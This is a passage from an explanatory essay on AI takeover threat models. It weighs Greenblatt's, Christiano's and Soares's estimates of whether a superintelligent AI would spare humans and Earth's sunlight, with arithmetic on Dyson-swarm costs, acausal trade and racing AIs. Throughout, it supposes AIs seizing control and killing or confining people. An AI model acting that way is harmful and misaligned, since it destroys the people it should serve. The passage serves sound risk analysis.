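- Somebody else might reward them for sparing us. This could be an alien civilisation they meet later, or a distant one they never meet, if each side can predict what the other would do in return. Philosophers call a bargain of the second kind acausal trade.

An AI might also leave Earth its sunlight out of caution. If it expects to meet stronger powers one day, it might not want a record of destroying weaker ones.

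Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive to save people at about 85% and the chance that such a motive would fail at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance of a small motive that works. He says it could fail because the AI might be too impatient to accept a short delay, several AIs might be racing each other, or an AI might never get round to something that mattered so little to it. After adding deaths from the takeover itself, he arrives at a 25% chance of human extinction and expects about half of all people to die. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the percentages reflect his judgement rather than measurements.

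### Would a slight preference pay for anything?

Several readers think this argument confuses two kinds of caring. One of them, in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, points out that if you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you buy only peaches rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might prefer a world with people in it, all else being equal, and still give them up for one more galaxy. A billionth of everything it could reach might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars.

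Greenblatt replies that he means concern strong enough to accept small sacrifices. Even people who try to maximise the total good, he says, would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He finds it plausible that some of this respect for those who already exist would carry over to AIs trained on human culture and commercial tasks. His critics answer that humans are only one case, and that no current training method reliably steers AIs toward such concern.

 

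Even if an AI had a strong enough motive to give up the sunlight, people might not get the outcome they want. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation and discard the originals. One reply to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024) argues that a little human kindness is compatible with any character from the Buddha to Stalin, so it is little help in predicting how an AI would treat us.

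The argument from trade has the same weakness. A distant buyer might prefer humanity frozen, copied or kept in a zoo, and might outbid one who wanted us left alone on a sunlit Earth. A commenter on Redwood Research's version of the notes puts the combined chance from all the reasons for caring at no more than 10–15%, mostly from possible trade with aliens.

Greenblatt became slightly less optimistic during the discussion. He later estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He estimated about a 75% chance that trade would give them enough incentive, provided they care about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial growth would kill most people, to about 35%.

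### Does the true cost change the argument?

The two sides disagree about motive. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI with no interest in us would not spare us, and Greenblatt agrees. Christiano and Greenblatt say that a very small interest might be enough. Yudkowsky's analogy to Arnault is consistent with this, since Arnault can buy whatever he wants. Nobody has evidence that settles the remaining question of how often training would produce an AI with the right kind of small interest.

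An indifferent AI would not leave a gap of either the original or the corrected size. For an AI that cares slightly, whether the correction matters depends on how far it plans to expand. A simple gap gives up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output, about 14,000 times the billionth at the top of Christiano's range. If the Sun were all the AI would ever have, and it were willing to give up only a billionth of its resources, it would not leave the gap. Even the version with extra collectors near L1 would require twice that amount. If the AI expected to reach a hundred billion other stars, the simple gap would take only about one part in 10¹⁶ of its resources (arithmetic).

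The correction matters more to a builder choosing between ways of sparing people. Feeding everyone on bacteria would take about 4 terawatts, less than a billionth of the power lost by leaving a simple gap in the collectors (arithmetic). Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very small motive to spare people might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, or preserve them only as computer simulations of their brains. So the survival of people would be weak evidence that Earth would keep its daylight. Forests and wild animals would be spared only if the builder also cared about them, or about people's wish to live among them.

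In a race between AIs, leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth's sunlight would hardly matter, but delaying construction could. Giving up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the power throughout construction would delay Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm by less than an hour. A builder who lost a month to protect Earth's climate would have a swarm about 8% smaller than its rival's for as long as both kept growing (arithmetic). Builders under that pressure might leave the gap but still ruin the planet to avoid a delay.
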